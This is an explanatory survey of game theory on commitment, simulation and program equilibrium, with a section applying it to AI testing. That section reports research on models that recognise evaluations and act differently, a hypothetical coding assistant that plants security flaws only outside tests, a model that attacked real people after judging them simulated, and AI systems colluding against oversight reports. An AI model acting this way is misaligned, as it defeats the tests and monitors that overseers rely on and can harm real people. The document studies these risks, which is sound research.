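| **Trust** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Walk out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

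If the robot cooperates with probability x, Alice expects 20x − 100(1 − x) = 120x − 100 from trusting it, so she should trust it only if x is at least 5/6. But if there is any chance that she will trust it, Bob does best to send a robot that always defects. Alice therefore walks out in every Nash equilibrium, and both get 0.

Bob is the leader here because he fixes the robot's decision rule before Alice decides. He cannot change the rule afterwards, but it is a commitment only if Alice knows it, and she has to pay to learn it.

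### The robot's action and the robot's rule

As in the earlier diagrams, C is the leader's choice of rule, which here is Bob's choice of robot. C determines the robot's action, D_B, and Alice's decision is D_A. In what Kovařík and colleagues call pure-strategy simulation, Alice sees the value of D_B. She can do this before the robot acts if she can run a copy of it on the same inputs with the same random numbers. In mixed-strategy simulation, she sees C, and so the probability of each action, but not which action is drawn.

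Kovařík and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with rock-paper-scissors. Bob could send "Uniform-bot", which picks each option with probability 1/3 using its own random number generator. Or he could choose at random between sending Rock-bot, Paper-bot and Scissors-bot, each of which always plays the move in its name.

| What Bob sends | Alice sees the rule, C | Alice sees the action, D_B |
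|---|---|---|
| Uniform-bot | learns nothing useful | wins every time |
| Rock-bot, Paper-bot or Scissors-bot, at random | wins every time | wins every time |

Bob plays each option a third of the time in both rows, but the randomness comes after C in the first row and before C in the second. In the second row, it is part of Π_C, the rule Bob uses to pick a robot. Alice does not see Π_C in either simulation.

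Alice also decides whether to simulate, just as the attackers decided whether to give up some of their payoff to look. Both papers assume that the robot can't react to being simulated and that Alice plays a best response to what she learns from simulating. The 2024 paper also assumes that she breaks ties in Bob's favour.

### Seeing the action

Suppose a simulation lowers Alice's payoff by 2 and shows her what the robot will do. She then trusts it if it will cooperate and walks out otherwise.

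They cannot settle on Bob always cooperating and Alice always checking. If Bob always cooperated, Alice would save the 2 and trust him blindly, and Bob would then send a robot that defects. In equilibrium, both of them have to randomise. If Bob's robots cooperate with overall probability x, Alice's payoffs are

trust blindly: 120x − 100

simulate: 20x − 2.

These are equal at x = 0.98. Bob gets 20 by cooperating, whether or not Alice simulates. He gets 100 by defecting if she trusts him blindly, and 0 if she simulates. He is therefore indifferent between cooperating and defecting when she simulates 80 per cent of the time. Alice's expected payoff is 17.6 and Bob's is 20, so both do better than without simulation.

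Alice is willing to pay for the simulation only because 2 per cent of robots defect. Checking saves her 100 in those cases, or 2 on average, which is exactly what the simulation costs. If it cost 1 instead, Bob would defect only 1 per cent of the time, but Alice would still simulate 80 per cent of the time, because how often she simulates depends only on Bob's payoffs.

Kovařík and colleagues (2023) prove a general version. A generalised trust game is one in which letting Bob commit to a pure action would make both players strictly better off than in any Nash equilibrium. In every such game without certain payoff ties, letting the other player simulate Bob's action adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to all the original ones, provided that simulating reduces that player's payoff by a small enough amount.

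The old equilibrium can also survive. If Bob's robots cooperate at most 10 per cent of the time, Alice would find too few cooperative ones to cover the cost of simulating, so she walks out without doing it. The theorem shows that a better outcome is possible but doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it.

### Seeing only the probabilities

Now suppose the simulation shows Alice x, the robot's probability of cooperating, but not what it will do this time. If she trusts the robot, Bob's expected payoff is

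20x + 100(1 − x) = 100 − 80x.

| Robot's probability of cooperating | Alice's payoff from trusting | The same, after paying 2 to simulate | Bob's payoff if trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% (100/120) | 0 | −2 | 33.3 |

Alice will still trust a robot that defects one time in a hundred, so Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time. By the same reasoning, he can lower the rate to 85 per cent, where Alice just recovers the cost of the simulation. He can go lower still, because Alice can't get that money back once she has paid it, and she will then trust any robot that cooperates at least 100/120 of the time, or about 83 per cent.

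The simulation is then worthless to her. If there is any chance that she will trust a robot, Bob never sends one that cooperates more than 5/6 of the time, so trusting never earns her more than 0 and simulating always loses her 2. She therefore doesn't simulate, which returns them to the original game, and she walks out. As in the recurring game with costly observation, the follower no longer has a reason to find out the leader's mixture because the leader is free to commit to one.

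The problem arises because information about the robot has a price. If the robot's probabilities were printed on its case, Bob would send the robot that cooperates 5/6 of the time and Alice would trust it. Bob would get 33.3, and Alice would still get nothing.

Bob would gain by giving up the robot's private source of randomness. If he could send only robots that always cooperate or always defect, seeing the rule would be the same as seeing the action, and the equilibrium in which he gets 20 would return.

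Alice could also fix the problem if she could make a commitment of her own. Suppose she binds herself to trust a simulated robot only if it cooperates at least 95 per cent of the time. In one equilibrium, Bob has a 98 per cent chance of sending a robot that just meets this standard, and otherwise sends one that always defects. Alice simulates 76 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts blindly. She gets 11.7 and Bob gets 24. Her commitment has to be binding because, after simulating a 90 per cent robot, she would still do better to trust it. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) exclude such commitments by assuming that she always makes her best response.

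### A middle level of trust

In another version of the game, Alice can trust the robot partially, for example by registering the business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Alice and Bob then get 10 each if the robot cooperates, but she loses 25 and he gains 25 if it defects. The robot can't tell partial trust from full trust.

Partial trust gives Alice an expected payoff of 35x − 25. Full trust is at least as good as partial trust if

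120x − 100 ≥ 35x − 25,

which means x ≥ 75/85, or about 88.2 per cent. (The paper prints this as 88.3 per cent and the earlier 100/120 as 83.5.) If Bob's robot is any less honest, a simulation leads Alice to switch to partial trust, and Bob's payoff falls from 29.4 to at most 14.3. He therefore stops at 75/85. Alice gets 5.9 from trusting that robot, which leaves her something with which to pay for the simulation.

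Alice would still have no reason to pay for a simulation if Bob always sent this robot. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues describe, he sometimes sends one that always defects. If a simulation costs 2, he does so 8 per cent of the time. Simulating a defecting robot saves Alice the 25 she would lose by partially trusting it, so the average saving is 0.08 · 25 = 2, which equals the cost. She simulates about 31 per cent of the time and otherwise trusts partially.

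| What the simulation shows | Partial trust available? | Best equilibrium payoffs (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | either | 0, 0 |
| The action | either | 17.6, 20 |
| The probabilities | no | 0, 0 |
| The probabilities | yes | 3.4, 17.2 |

Even with partial trust, both players do better if the simulation reveals the action.

The general theorem covers games in which Alice can walk out or choose among several levels of trust. With more trust, both players gain more if the robot cooperates, and Alice loses more if it defects. The theorem assumes that some lower level of trust offers Alice a better ratio of possible gain to possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratio is 10 to 25 for the lower level and 20 to 100 for full trust. The theorem also assumes that Bob gains enough from full trust and cooperation, compared with his other payoffs. Under these conditions, if simulating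 the probabilities reduces Alice's payoff by a small enough amount, simulation adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

### Robots that see Alice's move first

The benefit from partial trust disappears if the robot can see how far Alice trusts it. Bob can then send a robot that always defects when she trusts it partially and cooperates 5/6 of the time when she trusts it fully. Alice's best alternative to full trust is now to walk out, so Bob no longer has to leave her any profit. He would get 33.3 instead of 29.4 from a trusted robot, but Alice can't recover the cost of a simulation, so she never trusts the robot.

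Kovařík and colleagues (2024) prove that this holds generally. If the robot observes Alice's move before acting, and never picks an action when another would be better for both players, then simulating its probabilities never adds an equilibrium that is better for both. The basic trust game is a special case because the robot's action matters only if Alice trusts it, so it makes no difference whether the robot sees her decision.

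An edge from C to D_A therefore has no value when there is an observation edge from D_A to D_B. The robot can punish every move except the one Bob wants, which lowers Alice's payoff to what she can guarantee herself.

Seeing less can also be better for both players. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues (2023), Alice and Bob can start a business that earns each of them 100, after which Bob protects his share with a four-letter password. If Alice guesses the password, she gets 200 and Bob gets −10, but a wrong guess sends her to jail. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't try. If she can simulate Bob's action, she learns the password, and Bob, expecting this, refuses to start the business. If she can simulate only his probabilities, she learns only that he picks a password at random. The 2024 paper uses this idea to construct games in which simulating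 the probabilities helps both players and simulating the action does not.

There is probably no efficient test that identifies all the games in which simulation helps. The 2024 paper proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether simulating the probabilities adds an equilibrium better for both players than every original one. An efficient general method for an NP-hard problem would give efficient solutions to every problem in a very large class, and computer scientists don't expect one to exist. The 2023 paper proves a similar result for simulating actions. But it also shows that all the equilibria can be found in time proportional to the size of the payoff table if the payoffs have no special ties and simulating only slightly reduces the simulator's payoff.

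### What weights and tests show

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, says that simulation and testing are provably useful against mistrust in theory, but that researchers had yet to study them with real strategic agents. A real agent also differs from Bob's robot in how much a simulation can reveal about it.

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training. Together with the software and settings that turn them into text, they fix a decision rule, which gives a probability to every possible output in any context. In this sense, someone who has the weights has C. If they also had the exact context and random numbers, they could compute the model's next output and so see D_B in advance.

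But nobody can tell from the weights what the model would do in every context, so a tester chooses some contexts, runs the model in them and observes its outputs. Repeating a test many times gives a good estimate of the probabilities in that context, but reveals little about contexts the tester did not think of. The attackers at the airport also worked from samples, but they watched the same checkpoints they planned to avoid.

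*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of what a tester can conclude when an AI passes its tests. A company tests an AI coding assistant on 1,000 tasks and, if it finds no deliberate security flaws, uses it for 10,000 more. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant never plants flaws. If a misaligned one plants a flaw in 1 per cent of tasks, whatever the context, it passes all the tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so the odds that an assistant which passes is misaligned are below 1 in 20,000.

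The paper questions the assumption that the rate is fixed. The table below keeps the same setup and changes the misaligned assistant's rule.

| Misaligned assistant's rule | Chance of passing | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned | Expected flaws in use if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants a flaw in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Plants a flaw in 0.01% of tasks | 90% | 48% | 1 |
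| Cannot recognise tests, and picks the rate that yields the most flaws in use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Plants flaws only outside tests | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |

In the third row, the assistant reaches users only if it passes, so it chooses the rate r that maximises 10,000 · r · (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 1 in 1,001. Testing here catches most misaligned assistants and makes the others plant far fewer flaws than they otherwise would, but in the last row it does neither.

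### Models that recognise tests

An assistant that plants flaws only outside tests follows the same rule during and after them, "comply in a test, plant flaws otherwise", and its weights fix that rule as firmly as any other. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

In the diagram, the agent's decision has an observation edge from a variable E that indicates whether the situation is a test or real. The tester sees what the agent's rule prescribes when E is "test", but Alice cares about what it prescribes when E is "real". An agent that cannot tell the two apart has to behave the same way in both. Kovařík and colleagues (2025) represent this as imperfect recall: when the agent acts, it cannot tell whether its test has already taken place.

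Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores don't show whether the models would suspect a test unprompted or act on that suspicion.

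A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time and said it was aware of them in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72 and 11 per cent.

Evidence on whether models act differently as a result is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong.

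*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect in one recent model, based on a couple of days' work on a single task. The task was designed to tempt models into a shortcut, and Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34 per cent of runs. When the prompt opened by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose of a test matters more than the bare fact of one.

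A tester would need to know the size and direction of such effects to correct for them. Anthropic's audit found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

A tester with access to the weights can look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models and could separate test prompts from real ones in all of them. The tester can also try to change what the model registers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests,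 then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This amounts to changing the model's reading of E, which lets the tester see the part of the rule that ordinary tests miss. However, Hua and colleagues knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model.

Models also make the opposite mistake. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replicated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers count bad behaviour as evidence even if the model seems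 to think nothing is real. A rule that permits harm in simulations can lead to real harm whenever the model misjudges E.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

This assumes that Alice ends up dealing with the robot she tested. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) list this among the limits of their approach, since the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. Kovařík and colleagues (2025) mention HP's printers as a commercial example. The printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them several months after a software update. HP had programmed this delay, which made the change harder to detect.

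If Bob can replace the robot after the test, he has not committed to anything and is in the same position as the leader who promised to play bottom. If he does replace it, D_B depends on a different value of C from the one Alice saw.

Most people use commercial AI models through an interface that takes a model's name and returns text, so they can't see which weights produced the text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. Output from 11 of the services was statistically incompatible with the weights Meta had published. Compressing a model or changing its settings can also cause a mismatch, so the result need not mean fraud.

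A provider might also swap the model for only some requests, which saves money and is harder to notice. The agent's decision rule is then a mixture of two models, and no single answer reveals it. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect this from text alone. The auditor sends 200 prompts to the service and uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely that model would be to write each answer. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the auditor first corrects for a common shift. If too many answers still look very unlikely, the auditor flags the service.

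The method flagged honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, it caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. But it never did so when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by the model's own developer under ordinary user settings. Even when a quarter of the answers came from that older release, the method flagged the service only 7 per cent of the time. An unannounced change between close versions, probably the most common kind, can therefore go unnoticed.

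*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a way to check that a hosted model is the one advertised. A trusted auditor holds secret verification material and checks only the summaries of the model's reasoning that users can see. Other methods rely on special hardware, internal records or the model's internal states, and the paper points out that customers of hosted models usually lack such access. The auditor still needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use this check if the developer keeps the weights secret.

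Confirming an agent's weights confirms only part of its decision rule. A provider can add hidden instructions to every conversation, and *API-TAIL* deliberately treats a default set of such instructions as an honest difference in settings. The rule also depends on the agent's tools and what it has stored from earlier sessions. Two agents with identical weights can therefore follow different rules, and Alice would have to check these other parts too before she could treat the robot she tested as the one she is about to trust.

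## Two programs that read each other's code

Alice could pay to examine Bob's robot, but neither Bob nor his robot examined Alice's rule. If both players send programs, each program can read the other's code before it acts. Each player then commits to a rule that the other side can see, so neither is simply the leader.

Most research on this uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Player 1's payoff comes first.

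| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the only Nash equilibrium, both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 by cooperating. To get 3, a player needs to commit to a rule that responds to the other player's rule. If one player just commits to some probability of cooperating, the other still does best to defect, so the first does best to defect too.

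### Rules that depend on each other

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the everyday example of shops that promise to match a competitor's price. If two shops each promise only to charge whatever the other charges, any price they share satisfies both promises, so the promises don't determine the price. If each promises to charge a dollar less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both promises.

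The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma if each player's rule refers to what the other will do.

| Player 1's rule | Player 2's rule | Actions that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|
| do the same as the other | do the same as the other | both cooperate, or both defect |
| do the opposite | do the opposite | either one cooperates and the other defects |
| do the same as the other | do the opposite | none |

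In a mechanised graph, these rules give the arrows Π1 → Π2 and Π2 → Π1, as in an ordinary simultaneous game, but here each rule would need the finished version of the other as input.

Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, shows that if players see each other's rules perfectly and can respond to them in any way, there is no complete set of rules for them to choose from. He starts from Gauthier's proposal, in which each player has a visible disposition either to always defect or to cooperate only with players of the same disposition. But players can respond to those two dispositions in four ways, to those four in 16 ways, to those 16 in 65,536 ways, and so on.

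Even an infinite set of rules cannot include every way of assigning an action to each rule in the set. Suppose some set S did. Define a new rule that treats each rule s in S the opposite way to how s treats itself. The new rule differs from every s in how it treats s, so it is not in S, which contradicts the assumption.

One solution is to allow only rules that can be written as programs. The rule in Wärneryd's proof then becomes "run the other program against itself and do the opposite". If this program plays against a copy of itself, it never finishes. A game between programs therefore has to exclude programs that run forever, or specify what happens if one does.

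### Comparing the text

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other player's program and then outputs an action or a mixture of actions. The programming language has no loops, which avoids the problem of programs that never finish. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

If C1 and C2 are the submitted programs, the diagram has the arrows

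C1 → D1 ← C2 and C1 → D2 ← C2.

Each player chooses a program without seeing the other's, and only the programs' actions depend on the code they read, so there is no loop in which each player's choice responds to the other's. A player who wants to punish defection has to write the punishment into the program beforehand.

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits any other program against it faces defection and gets at most 1, so the two copies are a program equilibrium. The program only compares the two texts, so it doesn't have to predict what the other program would do.

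This makes cooperation fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program would defect against a copy of itself with an added comment, though the comment has no effect on what the copy does. Programs that implement the same idea in different code would also defect against each other.

van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in a later paper also called *Program Equilibrium*, look instead for actions that are consistent with what both programs say. But Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, object that many interesting pairs of programs have several such solutions or none, as in the table above.

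### Proving that the other program will cooperate

Barasz and colleagues use a program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs.

If FairBot meets a copy of itself, each seems to need a proof about the other's search for a proof, and so on without end. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they cooperate anyway. Let P be any statement. The theorem says that

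if arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then arithmetic proves P.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If P is provable in arithmetic, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. This implication follows from FairBot's code, so it is itself provable in arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable too, so both copies find the proof and cooperate.

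Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each looks for a proof that the other will cooperate. Mutual defection had seemed just as consistent, since both would defect if they found no proof. A program that instead cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect ends up defecting against its own copy.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets this reverse program. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and every proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. So the two programs must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

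FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it scores 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate.

An unlimited search would never end if no proof existed, so a real program has to limit the length of the proofs it checks. Two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But the limit causes problems when the other program cooperates only because its own search for a reason to defect has failed, since FairBot then needs a short proof that a search of the same length fails. Duclaux and colleagues find that some outcomes depend on whether such short proofs exist, which is an unsolved question.

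*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) raises the more practical objection that it may be impossible to prove anything about the other program's output if that program is a large neural network.

### Running the other program

A program can run code that it cannot analyse, so it could run the other program and copy its action. If both programs do this, they will run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies the resulting action. We call this the grounded program.

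When two copies meet, each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain ends after 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates, and every earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

To see whether a player could do better against the grounded program, suppose that player submits a program that cooperates with probability p. The simulated run makes its own random draw, so the grounded program cooperates with probability

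q = ε + (1 − ε)p.

The other player's expected payoff is then

3pq + 5(1 − p)q + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

At p = 1 this equals 3. The curve bends downwards, so p = 1 is best as long as the curve is not falling there. Its slope at p = 1 is 1 − 3ε, so always cooperating is a best response if and only if ε is at most 1/3.

| ε | Always defects (p = 0) | Cooperates half the time | Cooperates 90% of the time | Always cooperates |
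|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.40 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2.33 | 2.83 | 2.99 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 2.95 | 3.01 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 3.40 | 3.30 | 3.08 | 3 |

A program that occasionally defects gains 2 each time it does so against a cooperator. But the grounded program then defects 1 − ε times as often as its opponent does, and the opponent loses 3 each time. The loss is at least as large as the gain if 3(1 − ε) ≥ 2, which means ε is at most 1/3. Programs that always defect lose out whenever ε is below 1/2, so considering only those programs would set the limit on ε too high. At ε = 0.4, for example, a program that defects one time in six already earns slightly more than 3.

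*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a dilemma in which the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5.

The calculation also covers programs without a fixed probability written into them. Any program that finishes receives the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it has the same chance of cooperating in both. This fails if the program can tell the two apart, for example by reading the computer's clock. It could then cooperate in every simulation, defect in the real game and get 5, like an AI agent that behaves well only in tests.

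The 2022 paper also shows that three robust programs, FairBot, the grounded program and a slightly adjusted PrudentBot, cooperate in any pairing, and that each pairing is an equilibrium if ε is small enough. PrudentBot needs adjusting because the grounded program sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects. The text-comparing program defects against all three.

With three players, the grounded program has to run two others, so each run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. If ε is below 1/2, the runs can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which lets a program make its simulated opponents stop at an earlier step than it does.

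Programs can also influence each other continuously, through adjustable parameters. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) find that learners that only pursue their own payoffs switch from defecting towards cooperating once each player's parameters affect the other player's behaviour strongly enough compared with its own. In the dilemma above, full cooperation lasts only if the effect on the other player's behaviour is at least 2/3 as strong as the effect on the player's own, which is the same condition as 1 − ε ≥ 2/3.

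### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz's text comparison works in any game. The players submit the same text, which contains an agreed rule for each of them and a punishment for anyone who submits something else. The harshest punishment holds player i to its threat point,

vᵢ = min over the others' mixtures of [ max over i's actions of i's expected payoff ].

Tennenholtz proves that a set of payoffs, one for each player, is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when independent mixed strategies can produce it and it gives each player at least its threat point. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result for repeated games that was well known before anyone published it.

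In the prisoner's dilemma, both threat points are 1. Mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. In another equilibrium, player 2 always cooperates while player 1 cooperates only one time in three, which gives player 1 about 4.33 and player 2 exactly 1. Player 2 cannot gain by submitting another program, because player 1's program would then defect.

In the recurring leader-follower game, the threat points are 2 for the leader and 2/3 for the follower. The outcomes of all three earlier versions are equilibria of the same program game.

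| Play | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Where it arose before |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, left | 2 | 1 | move hidden |
| bottom, right | 3 | 2 | move seen |
| top with probability 2/3, right | 11/3 | 2/3 | leader's rule known |

Therefore, we can't tell which player gets the advantage of commitment just from knowing that both rules are visible. The leader can no longer get the 3.99 it earned earlier, when it could see the follower's move and threaten to respond to it. The follower can guarantee itself 2/3 by submitting a program that goes right one third of the time, because the leader can't predict the program's random draw by reading it.

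The players have to agree on one of these equilibria, and in Tennenholtz's construction they also have to agree on the exact text of their programs. *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (2024) adds that players may misjudge how much punishment is enough to deter deviation. Cooperation can then collapse and trigger very damaging punishments that nobody meant to carry out.

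Duclaux and colleagues limited players to eight programs, including FairBot, in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1. They found 21 extreme equilibria, which fall into three connected groups. In the first group, the players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, they both cooperate with probability 11/18 and get an average of 1.5 each. In the third, they always defect and get 0. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses FairBot with probability at least 1/9.

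In simulations where programs that earn more than average become more common, every population that started from a random mixture of the eight programs ended in full cooperation. With two more programs available, 97.5 per cent of populations did. This suggests that bad equilibria may be hard to reach, although suitable cooperative programs were already among those supplied. Some of these results also depend on an assumption about the unsolved question of proof lengths.

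### Seeing only what kind of rule it is

Wärneryd avoids the problem of the missing set of rules without limiting players to programs. Players may respond however they like to what they see, but they see only which class the other player's rule belongs to. With two classes and two actions, there are four rules. The rule "cd" cooperates with class 1 and defects against class 2, and the others are named in the same way. In this example, class 1 contains cc and cd, and class 2 contains dc and dd. The table shows how each rule does against cd with the payoffs used above.

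| Rule | Its class | Its action against cd | cd's action against it | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 1 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 |
| cd | 1 | cooperate | cooperate | 3 |
| dc | 2 | defect | defect | 1 |
| dd | 2 | defect | defect | 1 |

No rule does better against cd than cd itself, so both players using cd is an equilibrium in which they cooperate. Neither player can tell whether the other is using cd or cc, but they only need to know how the other's rule responds to a cooperator.

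With k actions and m classes there are kᵐ rules, which is more than m whenever there is a choice of actions. At least one class must therefore contain several rules, and this coarseness makes the set of rules well defined. Wärneryd proves a folk theorem for this setting. For any finite two-player game and any feasible payoffs above both players' threat points, some choice of classes gives an equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to these. However, the classes have to suit the desired payoffs, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides what is visible.

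Partial information about the other player's program does not always help. Suppose both players can always replace their programs with ones that look the same to the other side but take whichever action they prefer, for example because the other side has seen the programs only in tests. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure program equilibria then produce only the pure Nash outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

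They also measured how much information their eight programs needed to cooperate. Each program received a signal giving the probability that it faced each of the others, and cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing one it would cooperate with. If the required probability was 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the other program. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. If the required probability was 0.5, the threshold was 14 per cent for signals based on the programs' behaviour and 7 per cent for signals based on their code. If the programs required certainty, the signal had to remove all of the uncertainty.

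Duclaux and colleagues consider this cooperation undesirable in some settings. If one AI system is supposed to report another's misconduct, mutual cooperation between them is collusion against the people relying on the report. A designer might then want to keep the systems below the threshold.

### Language models as readers and authors

Most of the programs described so far were written for proofs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can read and write such programs.

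The reading test used 239 programs from a public library that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model read a program's code and answered whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The names in the code were also replaced with random strings to hide the programs' meaning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model answered directly and when it was told to reason step by step first. The last two models reason by default before answering.

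| Model | Original, direct | Original, step by step | Renamed, direct | Renamed, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2 | 79.7 | 41.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4 | 75.1 | 43.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 59.8 | 83.8 | 51.9 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 68.5 | 83.0 | 49.8 | 75.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.1 | 86.7 | 77.2 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 72.2 | 81.7 |
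| GPT-4o mini | 49.4 | 80.1 | 46.5 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.6 | 83.4 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 78.0 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | – | 83.4 | – |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | – | 84.2 | – |

o4-mini had the highest score, 88 per cent, on a version with only the comments and class names removed. Programs that made random choices, 85 of the 239, were harder to classify. All twelve models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the opponent in this test is as simple as possible, so the scores don't show whether a model could work out what two programs will do when each responds to the other's code.

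For the writing test, Kimi K2 played both sides of two games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. In each of ten stages, the model planned a strategy and turned it into a Python program. It could see the opponent's program from the previous stage while it wrote, and its own program could read the opponent's current code during play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

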